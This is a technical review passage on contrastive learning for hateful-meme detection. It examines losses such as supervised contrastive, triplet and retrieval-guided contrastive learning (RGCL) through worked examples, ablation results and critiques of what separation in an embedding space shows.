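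Kumari, Jain and Ekbal (2024), in *M3Hop-CoT*, report a better result for a related loss. Their detector of misogynous memes combines CLIP with a language model's explanations of each meme's emotion, target and context. They add three terms that they call "supervised contrastive", but the printed formulas contain no labels. Each positive pair consists of two representations of the same meme, one with the explanations and one without, and the negatives come from other memes. The full system had a macro-F1 of 80.3 on the MAMI test set, and removing any one of the three terms lowered it to between 76.2 and 77.9. Those are large drops for a single term, but the paper gives only p < 0.0553 for the comparison, which doesn't quite establish significance at the 5% level.

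### Matching memes that share a label

The supervised contrastive loss of Khosla and colleagues makes every example with the anchor's label a positive:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z_i,z_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{a\neq i}e^{\text{sim}(z_i,z_a)/\tau}}$$

Here *P(i)* is the set of other items in the batch with the same label as *i*, and |*P(i)*| is the number of items in that set. Khosla and colleagues also put edited copies in the batch, which this example omits for simplicity. The snail meme then has one positive, the skunk, and two negatives, the sprinter and the rose. At τ = 0.1, the skunk gets a probability of 11%, the sprinter 79% and the rose 11%.

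These probabilities determine the strength of each pull or push. The loss pulls the skunk closer with a strength of 0.89, which is 1 minus its probability, and pushes the sprinter away with a strength of 0.79 and the rose with 0.11. A hate-aware space needs these movements. The sprinter is a hard negative, an example with the opposite label that is currently close to the anchor, and it gets most of the push without anyone selecting it.

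When an anchor has several positives, it matters whether the loss averages before or after taking the logarithm. The formula above averages the logarithms, so each positive needs a high probability of its own. An alternative averages the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. It pulls hardest on the positives that are already close, and a hateful meme with one near-duplicate could get a low loss while all other hateful memes stayed far away. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the first version reached 78.7% accuracy and the alternative only 67.4%.

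Ordinary cross-entropy training reached 78.2% with the same network, half a point below the contrastive loss. That advantage disappeared when Khosla and colleagues fine-tuned the trained networks on 12 other image datasets, where the contrastive loss averaged 84.3 and cross-entropy averaged 84.7. Contrasting labels does not by itself make an embedding more transferable. It may also remove useful detail because, if taken to the extreme, it would give all hateful memes the same embedding.

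An older objective, the triplet loss, uses one positive *p* and one negative *n* for each anchor *a*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}}=\max\big(0,\;d(a,p)-d(a,n)+m\big)$$

where *d* is a distance and *m* is a margin chosen in advance. Khosla and colleagues show that it is a special case of their loss. For vectors of length 1, similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 correspond to distances of 0.89 and 0.63. With the snail as anchor, the skunk as positive, the sprinter as negative and a margin of 0.2, the loss is 0.89 − 0.63 + 0.2 = 0.46. With the rose as negative it is only 0.2. Once the negative is farther away than the positive by at least the margin, the loss is zero and the triplet teaches the network nothing more. The choice of negatives therefore matters a great deal.

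The margin ranking loss looks similar but compares predictions instead of embeddings. If $f(x)$ is the predicted probability that meme *x* is hateful, then for a hateful meme *h* and a benign meme *b* the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\max\big(0,\;m-(f(h)-f(b))\big)$$

If the snail meme scores 0.6 and the sprinter meme 0.5, a margin of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.1. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.1, the loss would be zero however close the two embeddings were. The loss also never brings the snail and skunk memes together, because every pair consists of one hateful and one benign meme. It can improve a classifier, but any effect on distances in the embedding space is a by-product.

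### Confounders and random opposites

Lippe, Holla and colleagues (2020), in *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes*, tried the margin ranking loss in the competition built on Hateful Memes, where their system came fourth. They also used UNITER, which did well on pairs of memes with the same picture and different texts, but poorly on pairs with the same text and different pictures, such as the snail and the sprinter. It evidently relied too much on the text. Lippe and colleagues call the second kind text confounders, while Kiela and colleagues call them image confounders.

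Their first remedy was to make these confounders three times as likely to appear in a training batch. They then added the margin ranking loss as a form of contrastive learning. They paired each meme with its same-text confounder if it had one, and otherwise with a random meme with the opposite label.

The extra loss did not improve AUROC. On the 1,000 test memes, AUROC was 79.06 without the loss and 78.14 with it. On the development set, it was 80.65 without the loss and 80.44 with it. Each figure comes from an ensemble of 15 models. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the loss made performance worse.

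The failure has several plausible explanations. The margin ranking loss trains almost exactly the ranking that AUROC measures, but cross-entropy may already have achieved most of the possible gain. The model may also have seen the confounders often enough without the new loss. Finally, many pairs must have been easy, because the 2,250 benign training memes unrelated to any hateful one were each paired with a random hateful meme. A model learns nothing from a pair it already separates by the margin. Since the loss acts on scores, the result is weak evidence about losses that act on embeddings.

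### Generated pairs

Only the Hateful Memes dataset comes with a large supply of confounders. *A Context-Aware Contrastive Learning Framework for Hateful Meme Detection and Segmentation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead generates counterparts for existing memes. Its system, HateSieve, erases the caption from the picture. A model that accepts images then writes a positive caption for what remains, and an image generator draws a new picture from that caption to produce the harmless counterpart.

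For the hateful counterpart, Su and colleagues use CLIP to find the most similar picture among the hateful posts in MMHS150K, a collection of 150,000 tweets with images, and take that picture and its text. Some counterparts keep the original picture or text when it passes automatic filters for fit. Each original meme anchors a triplet, in which the counterpart with the same label is the positive and the other is the negative. The method produced 42,344 triplets, 8,500 from the Hateful Memes training set and the rest from MMHS150K.

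HateSieve keeps CLIP frozen and trains six attention layers on top, which let the words of the text interact with patches of the picture. It trains them first with the triplet loss and then with cross-entropy on the dataset in question. Su and colleagues report these accuracies, where the Hateful Memes column refers to the competition's later test set of 2,000 memes:

| Model | Hateful Memes | Harm-C | Harm-P | Trainable parameters |
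|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small version | 69.0 | 71.9 | 65.4 | 0.65 million |
| Hate-CLIPper, small CLIP | 71.3 | 75.3 | 81.4 | 135 million |
| HateSieve, small CLIP | 73.5 | 83.6 | 88.8 | 3.6 million |
| Hate-CLIPper, large CLIP | 74.5 | 79.6 | 86.9 | 1.1 billion |
| MOMENTA | 73.3 | 83.8 | 89.8 | 7.7 million |

HateSieve clearly beats the other two systems built on the small CLIP and roughly matches MOMENTA. But it differs from them in its layers and extra training data as well as its loss, so the table alone can't show what the contrastive loss contributes.

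Su and colleagues come much closer with an ablation that kept the generated triplets but replaced the triplet loss with ordinary classification in the first stage. Performance fell, and on Harm-C and Harm-P it fell about as far as it did without any first stage. Both versions used the same data and network, so the difference should come from the loss. They show these results only in a chart, without exact figures. Accuracy also rose steadily as they increased the share of triplets used from none to all.

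In the generated pairs, the harmless counterparts often contain machine-made pictures and captions, while the hateful memes come from Twitter. A network could separate many of them by style or origin without learning anything about hate. Counterparts that keep part of the original meme reduce this problem but don't remove it. The pairs are also less closely matched than real benign confounders, since a generated negative can differ from its anchor in subject, wording and tone all at once. In a sample of 100, the counterparts' pictures were mostly closer to the original than random pictures were, but their texts were no closer than random texts.

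In a more recent test on real memes, Khanal (2026), in *ZeroR@CHiPSAL 2026*, used a loss close to that of Khosla and colleagues to fine-tune Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images, on about 1,068 Nepali memes. The loss compares each anchor with three memes that have the same label and five that have the opposite label, and is weighted at 0.3 alongside the classification loss. In an ablation that added components one at a time, the contrastive stage raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.79. The loss may not explain this gain, because the stage also adds a new classifier and up to five more passes through the data. A two-point gain on so few memes could also easily be chance.

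### Which negatives end up in the batch

A label-based loss can only push away the negatives it is given. Khosla and colleagues argue that large batches remove the need to search separately for hard negatives, and they trained with batches of up to 6,144 images. Work on memes usually uses much smaller batches, such as the 64 memes Kumar and Nandakumar used for Hate-CLIPper. If a random batch of 64 from the 8,500 training memes contains the snail meme, the chance that it also contains the sprinter meme is only 0.7%.

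In nearly every batch, the snail's negatives would therefore all be like the rose, which differs from it in both picture and text. The loss would still push them away from the snail, but the batch would rarely include the sprinter, its nearest neighbour. To supply such close negatives, Lippe and colleagues used confounders that annotators had made, and Su and colleagues generated counterparts. Mei and colleagues instead search the training set for the memes closest to each anchor, so they need neither annotators' confounders nor generated counterparts.

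## Retrieval-guided contrastive learning step by step

RGCL adds a search to ordinary training that finds the memes the current network places closest to each anchor. It then pulls the anchor towards the closest meme with the same label and pushes it away from the closest one with the opposite label. Mei and colleagues presented the method in 2024 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Their early draft, *Improving hateful memes detection via learning hatefulness-aware embedding space* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2023), describes the same algorithm with slightly different scores.

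### The network and its database

The default network is Hate-CLIPper with the element-wise product. CLIP stays frozen. Three trainable layers take the product and output the meme's final embedding, $g_i$, from which a linear head computes the probability of hate, $\hat{y}_i$. Training changes only about 5 million weights and takes around 30 minutes on a single GPU.

CLIP is frozen, so its output for a given meme never changes. The code in the public repository, *RGCL* (JingbiaoMei, 2024), therefore computes all the CLIP embeddings once and stores them, and training runs only the small layers on top.

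The final embeddings do change, and RGCL keeps a copy of them in a retrieval database along with the labels:

$$G=\{(g_j,y_j)\}_{j=1}^{N}$$

For Hateful Memes, *N* is 8,500. Every training step makes the stored embeddings slightly out of date, but re-encoding the whole training set after each step would be slow. Mei and colleagues refresh the database once per epoch (one pass through the training data). With batches of 64 memes, an epoch has 133 steps, so by its end the search uses embeddings over a hundred steps old. Training runs for at most 30 epochs.

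### Finding the positive and the negatives

For each anchor *i*, RGCL searches the database twice:

$$p=\arg\max_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}\text{sim}(g_i,g_j),\qquad h=\arg\max_{y_j\neq y_i}\text{sim}(g_i,g_j)$$

Meme *p*, which Mei and colleagues call the pseudo-gold positive, is the meme most similar to the anchor among those with the same label. Meme *h*, the hard negative, is the most similar among those with the opposite label. Faiss, a software library for fast nearest-neighbour search, finds both.

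The hard negative for the snail meme would probably be the sprinter meme, which has the same caption. Random batches rarely contain both, but RGCL pairs them in every epoch until another harmless meme becomes more similar to the snail meme.

The positive would be something like a sloth with the caption "Our new winger is warming up". It would probably not be the skunk meme, which has a different picture and joke. So RGCL pulls each hateful meme towards the hateful meme it already resembles most, while the supervised contrastive loss pulls it towards every hateful meme in the batch. In principle, this lets hateful memes form many small groups by topic instead of a single large one.

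The draft's formula for finding the positive can't work once training succeeds. It multiplies each similarity by 1 if the labels match and by −1 if they don't, then picks the highest result. A benign meme with a similarity of −0.99 to a hateful anchor would score 0.99 and be chosen over a hateful meme at 0.95. The accompanying text describes the search correctly, so this is almost certainly a notation error.

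RGCL also uses in-batch negatives, which are all the memes in the current batch whose label differs from the anchor's. Since 36% of the training memes are hateful, a typical batch contains about 40 in-batch negatives for a hateful anchor and about 23 for a benign one. Mei and colleagues include them to vary the training signal and keep it stable.

### The loss

Write $B_i$ for the set of in-batch negatives. The contrastive loss for anchor *i* is

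$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{RGCL}}=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(g_i,g_p)}}{e^{\text{sim}(g_i,g_p)}+e^{\text{sim}(g_i,g_h)}+\sum_{b\in B_i}e^{\text{sim}(g_i,g_b)}}$$

As before, the fraction is the probability of picking the positive. RGCL adds the usual cross-entropy loss with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{RGCL}}-\big[y_i\log\hat{y}_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\big]$$

Mei and colleagues print the second term without its minus sign, which would reward wrong predictions. Their 2025 extension has the correct sign.

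The contrastive loss has no temperature, unlike CLIP's loss. To see how much that matters, suppose an anchor has a similarity of 0.95 to its positive, 0.90 to its hard negative and 0.30 to each of 31 in-batch negatives. The table compares the loss as printed with a version that divides every similarity by 0.07, CLIP's initial temperature.

| | Similarity to anchor | Probability, no temperature | Probability, τ = 0.07 |
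|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-gold positive | 0.95 | 5.5% | 67.0% |
| Hard negative | 0.90 | 5.2% | 32.8% |
| Each in-batch negative | 0.30 | 2.9% | 0.006% |
| All 31 in-batch negatives | 0.30 | 89.2% | 0.2% |
| **Loss** | | **2.90** | **0.40** |

The push on each negative is again proportional to its probability. Without a temperature, the hard negative gets $e^{0.90-0.30}\approx 1.8$ times the push of an average negative, and less than 6% of the total. With τ = 0.07, it gets about 5,300 times as much as an average negative, and over 99% of the total. RGCL searches the whole training set for the hard negative, but its loss as printed has no temperature, so that meme gets little more push than an average negative.

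The effect on the embeddings is even smaller. When a vector turns by a small angle, its cosine similarity to another vector changes in proportion to the sine of the angle between them. That sine is 0.95 at a similarity of 0.30 and 0.44 at a similarity of 0.90. In this example, the hard negative therefore turns the anchor slightly less than a single in-batch negative does.

The balance improves as training separates the classes. If the in-batch negatives reach a similarity of −0.80, the hard negative is pushed away 5.5 times as strongly as each of them. But cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so the ratio cannot exceed $e^2\approx 7.4$.

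The same limits keep the loss well above zero. The best possible case is a positive at 1 and all 32 negatives at −1, where the loss is

$$\log\big(1+32e^{-2}\big)\approx 1.67$$

Even in this case, the positive gets a probability of only 19%. The minimum loss depends on the number of negatives and is about 1.9 for a typical hateful anchor and 1.4 for a typical benign one. With τ = 0.07, the minimum loss is practically zero.

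The printed loss keeps pushing away negatives that are already far away. This matters more than its high minimum, which is harmless by itself because adding a constant to a loss doesn't affect training. At τ = 0.07, a negative at a similarity of 0.30 is barely pushed any further, but without a temperature the loss only reaches its minimum when all hateful memes share one point and all benign memes share the opposite one. The small groups by topic would then disappear. *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* reports that training with hard negatives and normalised embeddings can converge to an arrangement of this kind, known as neural collapse. RGCL's embeddings seem to move partway towards it, as three hateful memes end up with similarities of −0.57 to −0.998 to their benign confounders.

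All of this applies to the formula as printed, which has no temperature. The list of default settings doesn't include one either, but the code may still apply one, which would make its behaviour more like the last column of the table. Contrastive learning libraries often have a temperature built in. MMSelfSup, which trains image encoders without labels, uses 0.1 by default.

A lower temperature would not necessarily work better. *Neighborhood-Enhanced Supervised Contrastive Learning for Collaborative Filtering* (2024) reports better results with low temperatures, but for a system that recommends shops and books. In Hateful Memes, new annotators disagreed with about 15% of the official test labels, and the training labels probably contain similar errors. When a meme is mislabelled, it is especially likely to be the closest meme with the opposite label to one that should share its label. A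 low temperature would focus nearly all of the repulsion on such pairs.

The loss printed in the 2025 extension is simpler, with one positive, one hard negative and no in-batch negatives. Even without a temperature, this loss gives the hard negative in the example a probability of 49% and pushes only that negative away.

### Linear head or neighbour vote

A trained RGCL network can classify a new meme with its linear head or with a KNN vote among the *K* most similar memes in the database. Mei and colleagues weight each vote by similarity:

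$$\hat{y}_t=\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{y}_k\,\text{sim}(g_k,g_t)\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $g_t$ is the embedding of the new meme, and $\bar{y}_k$ is +1 if neighbour *k* is hateful and −1 if it is benign. RGCL uses ten neighbours and the 2025 extension uses 20, because its scores stopped improving at about that number.

Suppose four of a meme's ten neighbours are hateful, each with a similarity of 0.95, and six are benign, each with a similarity of 0.60. A simple majority vote would label the meme benign, but the weighted sum is 3.8 − 3.6 = 0.2, which gives a score of 0.55 and the label "hateful". When all ten similarities are close to each other, the weights only change the label if the vote is nearly tied.

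The score is not a reliable probability. Ten hateful neighbours at 0.95 always give 99.99%, however often such a unanimous vote is wrong. Doubling *K* also makes the scores more extreme without making the classifier more accurate.

On Hateful Memes, the neighbour vote works about as well as the linear head. In the 2023 draft, Mei and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.0% for a vote on RGCL's embeddings and 78.8% for RGCL's linear head. A vote on Hate-CLIPper's embeddings reached 73.6%. Switching from Hate-CLIPper's embeddings to RGCL's raised the vote's AUROC from 78.5 to 83.1, which was still below the head's. A simple vote among ten neighbours has only 11 possible outcomes, so many memes tie and the ranking is coarse. In the 2025 extension, the vote reached an AUROC of 90.8 and the head 91.1.

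The head's boundary is fixed once training ends, while the vote changes as soon as someone adds labelled memes to the database. This difference matters little on the training dataset but becomes important for memes from other sources.

### Results on Hateful Memes

The table shows test results for models trained on Hateful Memes. Flamingo and LLaVA are language models that accept images.

| Model | AUROC | Accuracy |
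|---|---|---|
| CLIP baseline | 79.8 | 72.0 |
| Hate-CLIPper | 85.5 | 76.0 |
| Hate-CLIPper with RGCL | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| LLaVA, 13 billion parameters | 85.3 | 77.3 |
| Flamingo, 80 billion parameters | 86.6 | not reported |

(The University of Cambridge's *RGCL Project* page lists the 87.0 as an accuracy, but it is the AUROC. The 2023 draft gives 86.7.)

RGCL raises Hate-CLIPper's AUROC by 1.5 points and its accuracy by 2.8. This is a fair test of the loss because both models use the same network and training data, though RGCL had some extra settings that Mei and colleagues tuned by hand on the development set.

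Three training runs of RGCL with different random seeds gave an accuracy of 78.77 ± 0.25 and an AUROC of 86.95 ± 0.21. The paper doesn't report the spread for Hate-CLIPper. If the ± values are standard deviations and other versions vary about as much, a difference of roughly half a point or more between two three-run averages is unlikely to be due to chance in training. RGCL's gains are several times larger than that.

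Every run uses the same 1,000 test memes, so the variation between seeds doesn't include the error from the choice of memes. The accuracy gain amounts to 28 more correct labels. It would be significant at the 5% level if fewer than about 200 memes were labelled correctly by only one of the two systems. That is plausible for two versions of the same network, so the gain is probably real. The 0.4-point lead over Flamingo is much too small to establish which is better, though it's impressive that a network with 5 million trainable weights can match a model of that size.

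### Which parts of RGCL matter

Mei and colleagues tested many variants of RGCL on Hateful Memes. The default version uses one pseudo-gold positive, one hard negative, cosine similarity and equal weights for the two losses.

| Variant | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Default RGCL | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| No pseudo-gold positive | 86.0 | 77.3 |
| No hard negative | 86.1 | 77.1 |
| Neither of the two | 85.5 | 76.8 |
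| Two hard negatives | 85.9 | 77.3 |
| Four hard negatives | 85.7 | 76.0 |
| Two pseudo-gold positives | 86.6 | 78.5 |
| Four pseudo-gold positives | 86.3 | 77.4 |
| Cross-entropy only | 85.5 | 76.0 |
| Contrastive loss at half weight | 86.8 | 78.5 |
| Contrastive loss at double weight | 86.9 | 79.1 |
| Contrastive loss at four times the weight | 86.9 | 78.6 |
| Contrastive loss only | 86.5 | 79.0 |
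| Triplet loss | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Inner product instead of cosine | 86.1 | 78.2 |
| Euclidean distance instead of cosine | 85.7 | 76.6 |

**Retrieved examples.** Removing either the pseudo-gold positive or the hard negative lowers RGCL's AUROC by about one point and its accuracy by 1.5 to 1.7 points, clearly more than variation between seeds would explain. With both removed, the loss compares each anchor only with memes in its batch. AUROC is then no higher than with cross-entropy alone, and accuracy is only 0.8 points higher. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depends on retrieval, which fits the argument that random batches rarely contain the close pairs that a hate-aware space has to separate.

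The printed loss gives the one hard negative very little weight, so it is less obvious why it helps so much. Its push may be small but useful because, in every epoch, it moves the anchor away from the particular meme it is most likely to be confused with. In-batch negatives mostly push the anchor away from the middle of the opposite class, which cross-entropy training already does.

Adding a second hard negative lowers AUROC by 1.1 points, and using four lowers accuracy to 76.0%, the same as without any contrastive loss. Mei and colleagues note that research on text retrieval has also found no consistent benefit from extra hard negatives. Label errors are one possible cause, since a larger set of hard negatives is likely to include more mislabelled memes. In the worked example, though, even four hard negatives would receive only about a fifth of the total push. The size of the effect suggests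 that they have more influence in practice than the printed formula implies, as they would if the code used a temperature. Adding a second pseudo-gold positive changes both scores by less than half a point, so there is no good evidence that it hurts performance, but using four does seem to.

**Weights of the two losses.** The mixing ratio hardly affects performance. Between half weight and four times the weight, AUROC varies by 0.2 points and accuracy by 0.6. The 79.1% accuracy at double weight is not meaningfully better than the default's 78.8%. Training with the contrastive loss alone also works about as well. That loss doesn't train the linear head, however, so the predictions must come from a neighbour vote or a head trained another way.

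Mei and colleagues give a different reason for keeping cross-entropy. Without it, they found several memes that RGCL got wrong and the baseline got right. With it, they found no such cases. If that were true of the whole test set, RGCL would have corrected 28 of Hate-CLIPper's 240 errors without introducing any new ones. That would be surprising for two separately trained networks, so they probably inspected only a smaller set of memes.

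Replacing RGCL's loss with a triplet loss lowers AUROC by 0.3 points and accuracy by 0.1, differences small enough that they could be due to chance. The choice of which memes to compare seems to matter more than the exact form of the loss.

The measure of similarity makes a larger difference. Euclidean distance lowers accuracy by about two points with either loss. The inner product is cosine similarity multiplied by the lengths of the two vectors, so the network can increase differences in similarity by making its embeddings longer. This has much the same effect as a low temperature and removes the high minimum of the loss. Yet AUROC fell by 0.9 points with the inner product, which suggests that the high minimum is not what limits RGCL. A well-chosen temperature could still help, because the inner product also lets some memes have much longer vectors than others, which a temperature would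 not do.

### Searching by words instead of embeddings

RGCL's search results change as the network learns, so the hard negative should always be a meme that the network currently has trouble with. To test whether this matters, Mei and colleagues replaced RGCL's search with one that doesn't depend on the network. An object detector called VinVL lists the objects in each picture and their attributes. BM25, a standard text-search formula, then finds the memes whose captions and object lists share the most distinctive words with the anchor's. The results stay the same throughout training because the words don't change.

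| Search | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| By embedding, refreshed every epoch | 87.0 | 78.8 |
| By words, 10 to 100 objects per picture | 87.0 | 78.1 |
| By words, 72 objects per picture | 86.1 | 77.1 |
| By words, 50 objects per picture | 85.9 | 78.6 |

The best word search has the same AUROC as the embedding search and is 0.7 points less accurate, only slightly more than variation between seeds might explain. The case for updating the neighbours during training is therefore weak, at least on this dataset. The gap may be small because of the dataset's confounders. The sprinter meme, for example, has the same caption as the snail meme, so a word search would easily find it. The embedding search might have a larger advantage on memes without such close copies. It is also more convenient because it needs no object detector.

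### Variants that failed to train

One of the two changes that made training break down completely was replacing the pseudo-gold positive with a "hard positive". Mei and colleagues define both terms in the same words, apparently by mistake, but a hard positive is normally a same-label example that lies far from the anchor. Hateful memes attack different groups in different ways, so the two least similar ones may have only the label in common. Forcing them together could easily disrupt the rest of the embedding space. The most distant "hateful" meme is also more likely than most to be mislabelled.

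The other was to remove the in-batch negatives. The hard negative can change with every refresh of the database, so a loss that relies on it alone may keep pushing the anchor in new directions. The many in-batch negatives push it more steadily. However, the 2025 extension by Mei and colleagues appears to train well even though the loss printed in the paper has no in-batch negatives. It applies this loss only in a second stage, after a first stage has adapted a large multimodal model to the hate labels, and that better starting point may keep training stable.

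This extension, published as *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, reached an AUROC of 91.1 and an accuracy of 82.1% on Hateful Memes with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. Most of the improvement over the original RGCL comes from the larger model and its first training stage. Without the contrastive loss, the system reached 90.2 and 81.2%, so the loss adds only 0.9 points to each score, compared with 1.5 and 2.8 for Hate-CLIPper. The instructions in the JingbiaoMei repository recommend the contrastive stage for memes from other datasets, but say it isn't worth its complexity for people who only need good results on the dataset they train on.

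## What separation in an embedding space does and does not show

Mei and colleagues describe RGCL's embedding space as "hatefulness-aware". Better accuracy alone doesn't establish that, because a classifier can improve without any useful change in distances. The description covers at least three properties, and each needs its own test:

1. A linear head can split hateful from benign memes.
2. A meme's nearest neighbours mostly share its label.
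3. A small edit that makes a hateful meme harmless moves its embedding a long way, while a small edit that keeps the meaning does not.

### One property without another

A linear head can separate hateful from benign memes even when a meme's nearest neighbours don't share its label. In the earlier example of a topic vector with one extra number of ±0.1, the head labels every meme correctly, but a hateful meme's nearest neighbours may well be benign.

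Nearest-neighbour classification can also succeed where a linear head fails. Suppose hateful memes form two tight groups at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), perhaps attacks on a religion and attacks on a nationality, while benign memes form groups at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Every meme's nearest neighbours share its label, but no straight line separates the hateful groups from the benign ones. If the groups are equal in size, a linear head classifies at most 75% of the memes correctly.

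An encoder that ignored pictures could pass both tests on a collection where hateful and benign memes never share a caption, even though replacing the snail in the picture with a sprinter wouldn't change the meme's embedding.

Large movements in the embedding don't guarantee a usable space either. If every hateful meme and its confounder sat at opposite points, but which one sat at which point was assigned at random, any edit that changed the label would move the embedding as far as possible. Both the head and the neighbour vote would still do no better than chance on new memes.

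On the 1,000 test memes of Hateful Memes, adding RGCL to Hate-CLIPper raised accuracy by 2.8 points with the linear head and by 5.0 points with a neighbour vote. The larger gain for the vote is good evidence that RGCL improves the neighbourhoods, although the vote still mislabels about one test meme in five.

*A Tale of Two Classes* (Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct measure. For each example, it computes the share of the closest 5% of other embeddings that have the same label. On the Hateful Memes training set, where 36% of memes are hateful, randomly scattered embeddings would score about 54%.

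This measure is necessary because the usual one, the average distance within a class, gives a good score even when all the embeddings of both classes sit at nearly the same point. The supervised contrastive loss produced this failure in experiments on photos of plants, insects and mammals. Accuracy was above 90% when the two classes were equally common, but only 50% to 60% when the rarer class made up 5% or 1% of the training set. Hateful Memes is far more balanced than that, but a random sample of posts probably would not be.

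### RGCL's confounders

The evidence on edits that change the label is much thinner. Mei and colleagues annotated 101 of the 500 validation memes and picked out 24 confounder memes. Hate-CLIPper classified 16 of the 24 correctly (66.7%) and RGCL 20 (83.3%). They also present three triplets, each with a hateful meme, a benign image confounder and a benign text confounder. The table gives the values for Hate-CLIPper first and those with RGCL second:

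| Triplet | Similarity of hateful meme to image confounder | Similarity of hateful meme to text confounder | Hateful meme's predicted probability of hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.702 → −0.751 | 0.733 → −0.571 | 0.454 → 0.999 |
| B | 0.898 → −0.803 | 0.913 → −0.769 | 0.038 → 1.00 |
| C | 0.869 → −0.980 | 0.781 → −0.998 | 0.385 → 0.996 |

The hateful memes were between 24 and 45 degrees from their confounders without RGCL, and between 125 and 176 degrees with it.

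The similarities largely restate the corrected predictions. If a space has hateful memes near one pole and benign memes near the other, any hateful meme on the correct side will have a strongly negative similarity to any benign one, whether or not they share a picture. Showing that RGCL is sensitive to the edit itself would also require the similarities between unrelated hateful and benign memes, and between a hateful meme and a copy with a harmless edit. Mei and colleagues report neither. The nine alterations that Aggarwal and colleagues used to test detectors could supply the harmless edits.

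RGCL's accuracy gain comes from only four memes out of 24. Even in the best case for RGCL, where it corrected four of Hate-CLIPper's errors and made no new ones, a standard test for paired results gives p = 0.125. The 95% confidence interval for RGCL's 83.3% accuracy runs from about 64% to 93%. Mei and colleagues also tuned RGCL's settings by hand on the development set that these memes come from, and they don't explain how they chose the 101 memes or the 24. The three triplets are even more selective, since Hate-CLIPper misses the hateful meme in each one and RGCL catches it.

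The sample shows that RGCL can separate some hateful memes from confounders that Hate-CLIPper placed very close to them, but it gives almost no indication of how often it does so. The test set contains 400 confounders, which would allow a much better estimate. An evaluation could report each confounder's similarity to its original and the share of triplets in which a system labels all three memes correctly.

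### Does separation mean that the model has learned what hate is?

The argument that it does needs four premises:

1. Hateful and benign memes lie far apart in the embedding space.
2. This also holds for memes outside the training set.
3. Only the features that make memes hateful could separate new memes in this way.
4. A network that uses those features on one dataset has learned what hate is in general.

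Separation on the training set is almost worthless as evidence, because a network can separate meaningless classes. In *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) randomly flipped labels in a standard dataset of small photos. With the supervised contrastive loss, they could still reach zero training error after flipping up to 80% of the labels. Training time grew roughly in proportion to the share of flipped labels with cross-entropy but faster than that with the supervised contrastive loss, so the contrastive loss does resist meaningless labels better.

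RGCL's embeddings separate new hateful memes from new benign ones, but not completely. A vote among nearest neighbours labels 78.3% of the test memes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

The claim that only genuine features of hate could achieve this is much weaker. A network can rely on groups and phrases that are common in hateful memes without connecting the picture to the text, and overall accuracy doesn't rule this out. An ideal classifier given only captions could label about 80% of the test memes correctly, since only 200 of the 1,000 are benign memes that share a caption with a hateful one. Real caption-only classifiers do far worse than both this ideal and RGCL, so RGCL almost certainly uses the pictures too. But the best evidence that it combines picture and text correctly would be its accuracy on confounders, and the only evidence of that comes from the 24 memes.

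There is also reason to expect networks to rely on shortcuts. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) studied feature suppression, in which easy but irrelevant features keep a network from learning harder, relevant ones. In one experiment, random bits were attached to images of handwritten digits. A network trained with a contrastive loss to match altered copies of the same image could do so using the bits alone, and a classifier trained on its embeddings recognised only 61% of the digits. Adding a loss that used the digit labels raised this to 79%.

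In memes, a watermark or a familiar template could act like the random bits. RGCL is less exposed to this problem because it uses labels, which make most irrelevant features useless. But labels don't help against an easy feature that correlates with them, such as the name of a group that is mostly attacked in the training set. Xue and colleagues don't cover that case in their theorems, but they note that other researchers attribute it to a similar preference for simple solutions.

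The step from one dataset to hate in general is the least secure. Even a perfect classifier of Hateful Memes would have learned only how that dataset's annotators applied Facebook's definition, and RGCL's scores on memes from other datasets are far lower. Work on ordinary photos also suggests that wider separation can make embeddings less useful for other tasks. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared nine training objectives on ImageNet. Ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest accuracy there, 77.0%, and separated the classes least, but its frozen embeddings were the best for most other tasks. A variant based on cosine similarity reached 77.9% on ImageNet, but a linear classifier on its embeddings identified only 36.7% of car models correctly, compared with 60.3% for ordinary cross-entropy. With a neighbour vote, the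 figures were 19.0% and 28.9%.

This comparison is probably too pessimistic for memes. Telling car models apart requires details that ImageNet's labels ignore, while classifying a second hate dataset requires roughly the same distinction as the first. The differences also nearly disappeared when Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on the new task. Still, their result is a good reason not to treat a wide gap between two classes as a sign of general understanding. The evidence supports the more modest claim that RGCL arranges memes by features that predict the annotators' labels in Hateful Memes.

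### Class collapse

A contrastive loss can also separate classes so thoroughly that it erases the differences within them. Graf and colleagues proved that the supervised contrastive loss reaches its minimum only when all examples of a class have exactly the same embedding, an outcome known as class collapse. The *K* class points are then evenly spaced, with a similarity of

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

between any two of them. For hateful and benign memes, *K* is 2 and the similarity is −1, so the two classes sit at opposite poles.

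In such a space, a meme that calls for the exclusion of a religious group has the same embedding as one that mocks disabled people. The embeddings perfectly separate hateful memes from other memes, but no classifier could recover the target or type of attack from them.

The proof assumes that the classes are equally common and that the encoder can place every training example anywhere. Cross-entropy has the same ideal arrangement if the embeddings' length is limited, so adding it to a contrastive loss doesn't prevent collapse. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the supervised contrastive loss brought networks closer to collapse than cross-entropy did.

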